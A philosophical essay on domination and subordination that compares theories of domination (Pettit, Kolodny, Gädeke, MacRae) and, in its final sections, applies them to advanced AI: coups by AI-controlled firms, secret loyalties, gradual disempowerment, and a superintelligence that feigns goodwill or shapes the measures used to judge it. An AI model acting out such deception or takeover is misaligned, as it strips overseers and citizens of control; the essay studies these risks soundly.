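In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency contractor, that revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) examined monthly views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had climbed to about 3 million a month just before the revelations and fell to about 2.2 million within two months, a drop of roughly 27 per cent. They had not recovered by the end of the study.

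As far as anyone knows, the government had not punished anyone for reading these articles, so the result suggests that people will avoid lawful reading merely because someone powerful may be watching. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations, and some of the fall may be interest returning to normal. Penney found no similar drop in several comparison groups of articles, which is some evidence against that explanation, though the bombing would have raised interest in those articles less. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Sören Preibusch (2015) found that people took hardly any more care of their privacy after the revelations.

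Political scientists use list experiments to learn what people will not tell a pollster directly. The researcher splits a sample at random and shows one half a list of, for example, three politicians. The other half sees the same list with the ruler added. Each person says only how many she supports, not which ones. If the first half supports 1.1 politicians on average and the second half 1.9, then about 80 per cent must support the ruler, though nobody has stated an opinion of him.

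Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four such experiments in a web survey in China (*Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, 2019). Support for the regime was between 24.5 and 26.5 percentage points lower in the experiments than when they asked respondents directly.

The result was different in Russia. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used two surveys of about 1,600 people each in early 2015. Vladimir Putin's approval was 86 to 88 per cent when people were asked directly and about 80 per cent in the list experiments, so most Russians who said they supported him apparently did.

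When the same researchers repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, the lists showed support for Putin 10 to 20 points below the direct answers. Growing fear may explain some of this gap, but so may the method. The researchers also ran placebo experiments, adding an item that nobody had reason to lie about, and these lists undercounted support as well. People seem to lose track when a list gets longer. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the gap came from each cause, and they urged caution in using such lists. The same fault may have inflated the Chinese gap, though only a very large fault could account for all of it.

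Citizens of China and Russia know that their governments punish critics, so these results do not show how people would behave under a ruler who never does. The results do suggest that some of the support people express for such governments is insincere, perhaps more in one country than in another. Researchers cannot tell how much of it is insincere from the direct answers alone.

### The deferential wife

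It is harder to say what is wrong with sincere deference. In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, the philosopher Thomas Hill (1991) asks whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance. If servile people sacrifice only their own interests, we seem to have no right to complain. His best-known example is a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and takes pride in serving him.

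In his later essay *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) restates his diagnosis that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they do not know they have them or because they value them too little. He admits that this leaves out other ways of lacking self-respect. In *Repairing Self Respect*, Vasanthakumar (2026) draws on a common distinction between recognition self-respect, which means appreciating one's moral status and the treatment it entitles one to, and appraisal self-respect, which depends on meeting standards of conduct and character. The wife in Hill's example may have plenty of appraisal self-respect, since she is very good at being the wife she thinks she should be, so asking her whether she is proud of herself would not reveal that anything was wrong.

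Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, distinguishes Hill's deferential wife from a woman who defers grudgingly because she has no other way to get material security. The grudging wife is like someone handing her purse to a mugger, and better options would solve her problem. Hill's wife would defer even if she had good alternatives and her husband had no legal or social power to coerce her. In that case he would not dominate her in Pettit's sense, yet many people feel she would not be fully free.

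Philosophers have struggled to justify the feeling that the deferential wife lacks autonomy. If a person is autonomous when her true self governs her, the wife may be autonomous, because deference may be part of her true self. If we say instead that she lacks autonomy because her values are mistaken, we need to explain why someone with mistaken values doesn't govern herself.

Garnett argues that deferring to another person means treating their wishes as weighty reasons for action, whatever those wishes are. Someone who does this gives the other person a kind of rule over her, even if she freely chose the arrangement and would choose it again. Garnett accepts that this view is in some sense republican. It differs from Pettit's because it locates the wife's lack of autonomy in how she is disposed to respond to her husband, while Pettit locates domination in what the husband is able to do.

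(Whether she deserves criticism is another question. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) rejects two well-known arguments for excusing servile people on account of their circumstances.)

### Symptom, definition or separate harm

Douglass's experience counts against defining domination by its effects on the spirit, though one of his remarks might seem to support that definition. At about sixteen he fought off Edward Covey, a farmer with a reputation for breaking slaves, and he wrote afterwards that he might remain a slave in form but would never again be a slave in fact. But he also says he remained a slave for four more years. If servility defined domination, he would have ended his domination by beating Covey, even though his owner still had the same power over him.

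The definition would also count too many people as dominated. It would include the timid worker with a secure contract, and also free people who, as Pettit notes, defer to someone because they want patronage. A novelist who praises a critic's dull book may be hoping for a good review that the critic does not owe her. She looks much like a courtier who flatters out of fear, and real courtiers often hope for a governorship as well as fearing for their lives. Anyone who predicts that people would pander to a superintelligence needs to say which of these motives they would have.

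Guarded speech and fearful flattery are better understood as unreliable symptoms of domination, because they depend on whether people know about the power and how much harm they expect from it. Someone who never learns that she is in another person's power will show no such symptoms, though Pettit still counts her as dominated. A slave who rightly trusts her master completely will not show them either. Republicans can therefore use servility to explain much of what is bad about living under real masters, who are seldom so trustworthy, but not to prove that the slave of a perfectly safe master is unfree.

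A lowered sense of one's own worth is a separate harm that domination often causes. Mill thought that men had raised women to be willing rather than forced servants. But Hill's example of the deferential wife shows that this sense of lower worth can persist when the husband does not dominate her. Douglass's case shows that it need not develop even under brutal domination. Kolodny's concept of subordination depends more directly on people's attitudes. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, a weaker person can become subordinate by submitting to someone's power, for example by feeling grateful that it is not used.

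### A master who asks for criticism

A benevolent master who noticed all this might tell his slaves to speak their minds. But Colonel Lloyd's question sounded like an invitation too, and a slave cannot tell whether such an invitation is sincere. If she guesses wrong, she may lose her family. The master would have to listen to complaints for years without punishing anyone before his slaves believed him. This would probably work eventually, as they came to expect less harm from honesty, but they would have to start again with his successor when he died.

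Flattery would be harder to get rid of, because people can adapt it to whatever the master likes. Tiberius despised servile senators, so Messalla flattered him with a show of independence. Tacitus also reports that Tiberius once announced he would vote in a trial himself, openly and under oath. Gnaeus Piso asked whether Tiberius would vote first or last, explaining that he would have something to follow if Tiberius went first, but feared disagreeing with him by mistake if he went last.

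A secret ballot would have solved Piso's problem. An employer who wants honest opinions can likewise collect them anonymously, or sign a contract that forbids him to dismiss anyone for what she says. These measures work better than encouragement because they take away some of his power to punish critics, and so reduce his domination over employees where speech is concerned. Anonymity prevents him from finding out who criticised him, and the contract prevents him from dismissing them for it.

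Encouragement may do more for people's sense of their own worth. A person whose opinion changes a decision has some reason to think she counts. Sophia Auld's early kindness gave Douglass a start in reading that he never forgot. Encouragement would help the deferential wife in Hill's example less. If her husband told her he wanted her to have opinions of her own, she would try to form some because he wanted her to.

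## Uncontrolled power, unequal power and inferior standing

Livia's master can do as he likes with her. He is also far more powerful than she is, and everybody they know ranks her below him. These facts came together in real slave societies, so people can agree that something is wrong even when the master is kind, and still disagree about what it is. Pettit thinks it is the master's uncontrolled power. Other philosophers think this power would not be domination if Livia had as much power over him. Kolodny thinks the problem is her inferior standing.

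### Standing beneath another person

Kolodny reaches his view partly by elimination. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he doubts that "interference in choice" is a coherent notion. He thinks people who complain of such interference must mean either that others left them with worse options than they were owed or that others invaded their person or property. A master who never touches Livia and provides for her lavishly might give her little to complain of on either count. She would still have what Kolodny calls a claim against inferiority, a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy.

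His book *The Pecking Order* (2023) is about that claim. As Pettit summarises it, subordination takes three forms. One person may have power over another, as a master has over a slave. One person may have more power than another over third parties. Or people may, for no good reason, give one person more respect, courtesy and willing service than they give another. (Kolodny also separates power from authority, by which he means power that habit has made routine. Pettit leaves this complication aside.)

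The second and third forms cover people who have no individual master. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, imagines a society where drivers sometimes pick up hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, stop only for white people. Refusing someone a lift does not seem to be interference, so a Black hitchhiker cannot complain of interference. Yet a white hitchhiker can get things from other people that he cannot. Kolodny thinks caste works like this. A low-caste person may have no one particular superior, but every member of the higher caste counts as a superior.

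Kolodny also imagines a state that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people, where both punishments deter equally well. White people would have no more power or safety than Black people, but they would still have higher standing because the state would treat attacks on them as more serious.

Many inequalities of power are harmless. In *Relations of Inferiority*, Icardi reports Kolodny's view that a pupil may be her teacher's inferior without having any complaint about it. Kolodny lists "tempering factors" that make such inequalities less objectionable or not objectionable at all. The inequality may be brief, confined to certain settings, easy to escape or governed by egalitarian rules, or the two people may be equals in some deeper way. A pupil goes home in the afternoon, her teacher cannot tell her whom to marry, and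 in ten years they may serve on the same jury. None of these factors tempers Livia's relation to her master.

Kolodny holds that only individual humans can be superior or inferior to one another, and he calls it a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body. In the provider example, the firm could not subordinate its customers, though its directors might. Kolodny says the same of the state, which is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Pettit does not need to trace the power of a firm or government to the individuals within it, because on his account the firm or government can itself dominate people.

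### What goodwill can change

Pettit argues in his 2026 paper that goodwill affects domination and subordination differently. In the passages he quotes from Kolodny, greater power can become subordination in three ways. The stronger person may exercise the power. He may endorse it, for instance by welcoming it or accepting gifts from people who want to placate him. Or the weaker person may submit, by feeling anxious about how he will use the power or grateful that he does not use it, or by acting as if she felt these things.

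Pettit concludes that either party can end subordination without any change in the law. The stronger can refuse to use or endorse the power, and the weaker can refuse to submit. If Nora's problem in *A Doll's House* were subordination, he says, Torvald's complete goodwill towards her would be enough to solve it, though he would still dominate her. Pettit also infers, plainly as a criticism, that if weak people can end their subordination by being defiant, they ought to be defiant, and those who stay meek can only blame themselves.

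Kolodny could not accept all of this. The conditions Pettit quotes are alternatives, so removing one or two may leave another in place. Torvald can stop using his power and stop enjoying it, but Nora may still worry about it or feel grateful to him. His kindness would, if anything, make gratitude more likely. To end her subordination he would need her cooperation, which she might not be able to give after years as his doll-wife.

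Pettit also takes Kolodny to think that nobody can be subordinate without noticing the other person's power. In *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Valliere cites a passage of Kolodny's book that suggests otherwise. According to the passage, if people discovered an inferiority that nobody had recognised, some of them would also complain about the period before the discovery. They would be complaining about unequal power and authority, because nobody had yet looked down on them. Pettit uses a very similar example, of a woman who learns only afterwards that she was in someone's power, to show how domination differs from subordination.

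One man's goodwill does even less to remedy unequal power or inferior standing. Pettit assumes that his conclusion applies to these too, but a white hitchhiker who deplores his racial advantage still gets the lift. A lender would still accept Torvald's signature and refuse Nora's, however modest Torvald became.

Pettit has better evidence in Kolodny's account of government. Kolodny argues that officials need not be the superiors of other citizens if they meet certain conditions. Their power must have an impersonal justification, and they must use it only for impersonal reasons. Their decisions must apply to themselves too, they must answer to the citizens, and everyone must have an equal opportunity to influence what they do. Pettit asks whether officials must be forced to meet these conditions or may simply choose to. He quotes Kolodny's remark that equal influence "can rest on the disposition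 of people". Here Kolodny does seem to rely on good character where Pettit would rely on a constitution.

Mill's marriage shows how far the two accounts differ. Mill disowned his powers over Harriet Taylor but could not legally give them up. If she was neither anxious nor grateful, those powers did not make her his subordinate under the conditions Pettit quotes, but Pettit would say that Mill dominated her anyway. Kolodny could still say that Taylor had a complaint about her standing, because English law gave husbands more power than wives and treated wives as lesser persons. Her complaint would be against Parliament and her fellow citizens more than against Mill.

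Livia's master has no such excuse, because he could free her today. A man who keeps that kind of power when he could give it up endorses it, or comes close to endorsing it, however gently he behaves.

### Equally good shots

In 2018 Andreas Schmidt described a place where people have unchecked power over one another but nobody is inferior to anyone else. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* presents the case as a Wild West town where everyone is an extremely good shot. Whoever fires first is almost certain to kill. Nobody avenges a killing, and no law allows anyone to prosecute it.

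People with equal power often check one another, because anyone who attacks must expect the victim to hit back. Schmidt's example has no such check, since the victim is dead and nobody else will act. Schmidt holds that the townspeople dominate one another, and Lovett agreed in 2022. Pettit's definition seems to support the same conclusion, because each of them can kill a neighbour at will.

MacRae replies that domination requires unequal power. He argues that accepting Schmidt's view means giving up much of what philosophers usually say about domination, though he does not call the view incoherent. Philosophers describe domination as servitude, subjugation, mastery or a denial of equal status, and none of these descriptions fits a town of equals. He thinks that inferior status and mastery are central to what is wrong in the standard examples, including the kindly master and the decent husband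 in a patriarchal society. If domination does not involve them, it no longer explains those examples well. He also doubts that unchecked power among equals is always objectionable.

MacRae's strongest point is about mastery. Lovett writes in the same 2022 book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "to be dominated is to have a master". Everyone in Schmidt's town would then be both master and subject of every neighbour, which stretches the meaning of "master" a long way. MacRae is less convincing about ingratiation and looking people in the eye, which are also on his list. People who could kill one another with impunity would take great care not to give offence, and they would fail Pettit's eyeball test because every gunslinger has good reason to fear his neighbours.

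Usage is moving in Schmidt's direction. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination defined it as an unjust "imbalance of power", while in the 2025 revision domination only "typically" involves one. But people can object to life in Schmidt's town without calling it domination, so the word matters less than it may seem. Schmidt used the case to argue that relational egalitarians, who think equality is about how people relate to one another and not only about how much each has, could not explain what is wrong with mutual domination. Bengtson (2022), in *Republicanism and/or Relational Egalitarianism?*, answers that they can, on a plausible understanding of their view.

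Hobbes considered a similar situation in *Leviathan*. He wrote that, in bodily strength, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought that without a common power over people, this rough equality gives everyone a reason to strike first and so does not keep them safe.

Equality may be little comfort if everyone has the power to kill you. Suppose that each of a hundred neighbours has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of deciding to shoot you on any given day. You then have about a 97 per cent chance of dying within the year. If you lived instead at the mercy of a single master who was as likely to shoot you as any one of those neighbours, your chance would be less than 4 per cent. Hobbes would prefer the master, or at least a sovereign. Republicans reject both situations, and hope that a law which no one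 controls alone can protect people from their neighbours without making them anyone's subjects.

In a variant of Schmidt's story, a dying gunslinger always has time for one accurate shot. Anyone who shoots another person will die too, so the townspeople have a strong reason not to shoot, and killings become rare. They are much safer, but each still depends on his neighbours' wanting to live, because a man who is drunk, grieving or tired of life can kill whomever he likes.

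Hobbes's remark that the weakest can kill the strongest is true of slaves as well. If Livia cooks her master's dinner, she could poison him, and fear of this may lead him to treat her better or to hire a taster. Her ability to kill him does not let her leave his house, keep her wages or stop him selling her sister. She can use it only once, and she would probably be killed for it. Mutual vulnerability can restrain powerful people without making anyone free. Someone who worries that walls, guards or machines have put rulers beyond their subjects' reach may want to restore that vulnerability. Doing so would give those rulers a reason for caution, but it would not by itself achieve non-domination, which requires secure protection for the weak.

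### The mugger in the park

Whereas the gunslingers live without law, the gunman that Gädeke (2020) considers in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* lives in an ordinary society. He points his gun at you in a park at dusk and demands your valuables. Pettit says that the gunman dominates you, and for the moment your life certainly depends on what the gunman wants.

Gädeke asks whom a mugger in a park dominates besides the person he is pointing his gun at. If being able to shoot someone is enough for domination, he dominates everyone in range, including a sunbather who has not noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, domination is the same as interference. Pettit's awareness condition limits the mugger's domination to people he knows are there, so a visitor could escape it by hiding behind a tree. Gädeke thinks this still leaves out what matters most, which is how the surrounding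 society treats muggers and their victims.

If the police and courts punish mugging whoever the victim is, the gunman is a danger to everybody but, in Gädeke's view, dominates nobody. His power is "opportunistic", because it vanishes as soon as someone who can stop him turns up. If people instead tolerate or even encourage the mugging of women, the same man with the same gun dominates the women he has noticed, but not the men, because he would be punished for robbing a man.

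The mugger's power over the women is robust. It does not depend on his strength or on the park being empty, because onlookers will not stop him and a complaint will come to nothing. Gädeke calls the people who keep the sexist norms going "peripheral agents". They do not themselves dominate the women, but without them the mugger could not rely on getting away with it. The women he has not noticed, even those hiding behind a tree, suffer what she calls systemic domination, because prevailing norms deny them equal standing even while no particular man has power over them.

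On this view, domination is a position and not something a person does. A husband in such a society dominates his wife whether he welcomes his privileges or resents them. Gädeke therefore agrees with Pettit about the decent husband but disagrees with him about the mugger. She distinguishes the two cases for a political reason. If every mugger dominates the victim, she argues, then a white man who mugs a Black woman in a racist and sexist society does the same thing, in all relevant respects, as a Black woman who mugs a white man. Domination would then begin to look like ordinary crime, which the state can deal with by punishing offenders.

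Gädeke's account handles long captivity poorly. A careful criminal in a well-policed country might keep someone in his cellar for ten years. No social norm supports him and his neighbours would be appalled, but his captive is as much at his mercy as any slave. Gädeke allows that an enduring kidnapping might be a limiting case, and says we should ask why the neighbours noticed nothing and why the police did not respond. Sometimes the answer may be only that the kidnapper was careful. She also sets aside cases of a deity or an alien powerful enough to need no support from human norms, because she thinks of domination as a social practice among people.

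Kolodny likes much of Gädeke's account but thinks it is a theory of inferiority under another name. He asks who dominates when domination is systemic. On Gädeke's account, the peripheral agents do not. The people who are better off may have no power to affect those who are worse off, and he suggests we might call the better-off group dominant but not dominating. Gädeke also uses Pettit's phrase to describe the dominated as people who lack "a voice worth hearing". Kolodny answers that a learned slave might have such a voice and still be socially inferior in other ways.

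Kolodny thinks that people who worry about domination are mixing a wish for insulation from invasion with a dislike of social hierarchy. His diagnosis fits the examples. The gunslingers have every reason to fear invasion but have no superiors, while the Black hitchhikers have superiors who may pose no threat to them. Livia has both complaints, and resolving one would not resolve the other. If her master lost all his power over her but the neighbours went on treating her as a slave, she could still make the complaint that Easton and Douglass made about the free North. If the neighbours treated her as an equal but her master could still sell her, their respect would do little to protect her from him.

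Pettit can accept that Livia has two complaints, since he agrees that the wrong of slavery is overdetermined. But he should resist the idea that the complaint about power is only a desire for insulation from invasion, since he counts the power itself as a ground for concern. Unequal power explains the least on its own. Judges and surgeons have far more power than the people they judge or treat, and MacRae himself suggests that arbitrariness may be what makes some inequalities of power unjust and others not.

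All four theories find something wrong with the kindly master and with the decent husband under coverture, so the mugger and the gunslingers are more useful for choosing between the theories. Some of the verdicts below are inferences from what the philosophers say about other cases. Gädeke's verdict on the gunslingers is the hardest to infer. She thinks domination is endemic in a state of nature because the lack of institutions empowers the forceful, but Schmidt's townspeople are all equally forceful.

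| Case | Pettit: uncontrolled power | MacRae: unequal power | Gädeke: power that social norms support | Kolodny: inferior standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindly master | Dominates his slave | Dominates his slave | Dominates his slave | His slave is his inferior |
| Decent husband under coverture | Dominates his wife, whatever his goodwill | Dominates his wife | Dominates his wife, even if he resents his position | His wife has inferior standing, which his goodwill alone cannot cure |
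| Mugger | Dominates people he knows he can shoot | May dominate his victim, since their power is unequal, but inequality is not enough by itself | Dominates only where social norms let him go unchallenged | Invades his victim's rights, but the encounter is too brief to make her his inferior in an objectionable way |
| Gunslingers | Dominate one another, as Schmidt and Lovett hold | Do not dominate one another | Unclear | Nobody is inferior, though all have reason to fear invasion |

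## Whether benevolent holders of advanced AI would dominate

In the provider example, a firm's AI runs a country's payments, health care and policing. The master is harder to identify here than in slavery. It may be the firm, if its directors control the AI, or the AI itself, if they no longer do. Republicans need to know which, because being dominated means depending on someone's will.

### People who control AI, and AI that nobody controls

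With current AI products, the will that could dominate users usually belongs to the people behind the product. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a personal assistant that will not let its user buy meat because its built-in values forbid it. According to the paper, if this coerces her, the main coercer is the person or organisation that set those values.

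*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) summarises a more hopeful conclusion that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram reached in 2022. They argue that an algorithm cannot dominate anyone because it has no will, and that a borrower whose bank uses one no longer depends on whether the loan officer is hungry or dislikes her. But they accept that an algorithm may transmit the will of its creators. They think automated rule could reduce domination if the people's representatives put it in place and citizens can contest its decisions.

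AI alignment means making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend it to have. Successful alignment would not end the danger of domination, because it could give the AI's controllers the power the AI would otherwise have had. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out, a few people in control of a sufficiently advanced and obedient AI could take over humanity if they chose, in whatever way they preferred.

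### The provider, condition by condition

Suppose the provider's directors control its AI. Ines, a journalist in the country, has never had any trouble from the firm, but it can interfere with her in all three of the ways Pettit lists. It can remove an option by freezing her account, so that she cannot pay for a train to a demonstration. It can replace an option with a worse one by letting her publish but moving her down the queue for an operation if she does. It can misrepresent her options by having the AI that advises her on treatment tell her, falsely, that nothing can be done.

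The directors know they can do these things, so the example meets Pettit's awareness condition. Only their own inclination stops them, since they can change the firm's terms at will and the police work for them. The choices at stake include speech, travel and association, which are basic liberties. On Pettit's definition the firm clearly dominates Ines. Carter and Kramer would ask how likely the firm is to interfere with her, and whether investigating the firm would make interference more likely. Gädeke's theory fits the example less well, because she thinks domination rests on social norms, and a firm with automated police would not need anyone's approval.

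Suppose a rival firm sells the same services. The provider can then treat Ines worse only until leaving becomes worth the trouble. If switching would cost her a week's income, the firm can impose on her anything she minds less than losing that income. The rival's presence protects her payments and medical care well, provided the rival will take her, but it doesn't help with policing, because she cannot choose who patrols her street. If the two firms honour each other's blacklists, they are a latent team, and neither will serve her once one has blacklisted her.

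A court that can give the firm binding orders would protect Ines better, but only if it can enforce them. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball 2026), the first post on an OpenAI blog about preserving individual rights, opens with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" can hold back power. A court whose officers, payroll and records all depend on the firm's AI would have little more than written rules to restrain the firm. It would need its own police, or a way to override the AI that the firm could not disable. It would also need law to apply beyond the firm's own terms of service. If it can enforce only those terms, and the firm can rewrite them at a month's notice, Ines's protection is assured for only a month.

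Finally, suppose that the firm's engineers and police officers are humans who can refuse orders. Ines has no say over them, and they may refuse orders to help her as easily as orders to harm her. They check the firm without giving her any control over it. Even so, she is much safer than if the directors needed nobody's help.

### Ruling without soldiers or officials

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Soldiers must obey and officials must keep working, and any of them may refuse or warn the public. AI that could do their jobs would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without them. The report describes three dangers. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems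 that others adopt, for instance in the army. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that arresting the country's opposition journalists takes the cooperation of twenty officers. Each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop the arrests. If the officers decide independently, the order succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. If obedient machines replace fifteen of them, it succeeds 59 per cent of the time, and if machines replace all twenty, it always succeeds. (The sum is kind to human officers, who influence one another and whom a ruler can dismiss until he finds enough willing ones.)

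Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes from AI, with automated police that could predict and prevent unrest, would depend on its citizens even less, and their work would no longer give them bargaining power.

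Whether a ruler needs other people's support matters to the republican case even if the ruler is good. A king who is gentle partly because he needs his army has less uncontrolled power than one who needs nobody, though their subjects may live the same way. The second king's good treatment of his subjects would depend only on his character.

### Losing control when nobody takes it

Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a scenario in which people lose power to AI without anyone planning a coup. Companies hand decisions to AI because competitors that do so are faster, and governments do so because it is cheaper and other countries are doing it. Politicians ask AI systems about existing law, which laws to pass and how to write them. The resulting state might look "highly efficient and even benevolent", with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue but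 change very little. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people may struggle even to meet their basic needs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A long halt in progress would give people time to notice and respond. But the scenarios don't require anyone to have bad intentions, so good intentions would not prevent them.

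It is hard to say who dominates whom here. A minister who went back to human civil servants might lose office to someone who promised faster service, and each AI system may be doing only what somebody asked. If nobody can interfere with citizens at will, nobody dominates them under Pettit's definition, and the process is like the landslide that keeps the cyclist at home. This is awkward for republicans, because citizens have lost the control over public power that republicans think they need.

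Republicans can recover part of the complaint. As people lose influence over the state, they lose their checks on the powers its agencies still hold. The tax office, for example, can still empty someone's account, but voters can no longer do anything about it. Citizens might then have many masters, none of whom set out to dominate them. But if an agency cannot change what its AI systems do, citizens do not depend on its will. Unless the systems have wills of their own, the complaint is then about the loss of self-government rather than domination. Pettit's usual remedies would not help much in that case, because they work by restraining whoever holds power.

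### The friendly superintelligence

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and with luck might become their pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects even to the lucky outcome. Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field, want to make sure that it is friendly. Sparrow applies Pettit's (1997) three conditions for domination and concludes that a friendly superintelligence would still dominate us, even if it let us do as we liked, because it could interfere in our choices without reference to our interests. He expects people to pander to such an AI, much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them.

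Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI might ask us what we want and then do it, leaving the decisions to us. He answers that people must also be able to stop a power that no longer persuades them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit it.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a more modest arrangement in which a superintelligent system has one defined job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Its mandate needs regular renewal, and human institutions may suspend or dissolve it. This resembles an independent central bank, which legislators can accept because they can judge its results and change its mandate. Rost doubts that they could do the same with a system whose reasoning nobody can follow and which can influence the measures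 they use to judge it. A formal right to override the system is not enough if nobody can use it in practice. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, but here the power comes from the gap in ability, and Rost thinks Pettit's theory needs new work before it can address that.

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI whose friendliness is hardwired. He argues that if the AI merely never wants to harm us, we remain subject to its whims, because it could harm us if it wanted to. He admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. For us to be free, the AI would have to be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. Sparrow is unsure whether something with such limits would be an agent at all, and he doubts that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. He also thinks fixing its motives would be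 risky, because its idea of our interests might come to differ from ours.

If Sparrow's doubt about agency were correct, it would undermine his own conclusion, since something that is not an agent cannot be a master. His distinction between never wanting to harm us and being unable to want to is also less sharp than his argument requires. Pettit allows that an internal disability, such as a deep-seated neurosis, can reduce someone's power over others, and an AI's built-in inability to wish people harm looks like a disability of this kind. If the provider's engineers can remove it by retraining the AI, Ines is at the mercy of whoever instructs them. If nobody can remove it, no person has that power over her, but she has to live with whatever the engineers once thought was good for her.

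### Whether God would dominate us

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.
4. So we should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, meaning an agent with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness. This God need not belong to any particular religion or ever intervene in the world. Sparrow's reasons seem to apply equally well to this God. A good God who interferes only for our benefit is still a benevolent dictator, and nobody can overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. People do not usually deny that a perfectly good God is an agent, even though he cannot have immoral desires. Sparrow's argument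 therefore implies that we should hope God does not exist, so anyone who hopes that he does must reject one of its premises.

Luck rejects the first. In his story, a friendly superintelligence gives humanity technologies that make people decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. If the AI can never act against human interests, humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that we should want an agent that optimises our freedom, giving us as much as possible but keeping the power to interfere when that is right. He compares such an agent to a parent. Anca Gheaus argued in 2021 that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing it entirely would deprive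 children of adequate care and intimacy. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults need looking after as children do.

Luck's story shows that somebody should be able to stop humanity from attacking the aliens, but not that this somebody should be beyond everyone's control. Republicans already want the state to stop terrorists, and Pettit does not call this domination if the terrorists share control of the law equally with everyone else. Similarly, a court with alien judges could stop the attack in the story. To make his point, Luck needs a case where only an uncheckable power could prevent the wrong. He might reply that his story is such a case, because no ordinary court could restrain people armed with a superintelligence's inventions.

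Sparrow has to defend a strong form of the first premise, that we should want no master at all, not merely as much freedom as a good master would leave us. He wavers on this in his paper, allowing that in some circumstances we might do well to agree to become an AI's pets. He could also accept the conclusion about God and still recommend, as he does, that people stop building superintelligence, since they have no such choice about God.

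Luck grants the third premise, and with it Sparrow's claim that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us. He must defend the view that domination by the right agent can be better than freedom, and anyone acting on that view must also be able to recognise the right agent. Luck is not especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right agent. He finds unexpected support in Pettit, who wrote in 1997 that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he had described.

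### A master who never changes

Carter and Shnayderman dismissed the idea of a near-saintly master as wildly unrealistic, but an AI might never change its mind, go bankrupt or die. If its values were good and stable, the chance of wrongful interference could stay close to zero for centuries. Carter and Kramer would then have to say that people living under it were about as free as people with no master. Republicans would disagree, but they could no longer reply that no real master is that reliable.

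The AI's reliability would depend partly on how often its makers replaced it. If they replaced it every two months, and each new version had a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw in its values, the chance of at least one flawed version over ten years would be about 45 per cent. If they never replaced it, they would avoid this risk but could never correct a flaw it had at the start.

People would also need a way to know that the AI was reliable. A good AI would treat them well, but so would a bad one that was waiting for a better moment to act, so a long record of good treatment is weaker evidence than it seems. If Rost is right that a superintelligence could also shape the measures people use to judge it, the record would be weaker evidence still. Ines might be safe but have no good reason to think so. On the evidence available to her, the probability of interference would not be close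 to zero, and she could object to that without accepting the republican theory of freedom.

Suppose she somehow did have good evidence. Price's complaint about depending on "a creature no better than ourselves" would not apply to something far wiser and kinder than any human, and he had already made an exception for perfectly dependable rulers. Pettit would still object that the AI could interfere if it chose and that nobody could take that power away. This objection will not persuade someone who never thought the slave of a perfectly safe master was unfree, though even that person might hesitate to create a master whom nobody could ever remove.

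### AI firms in late 2026

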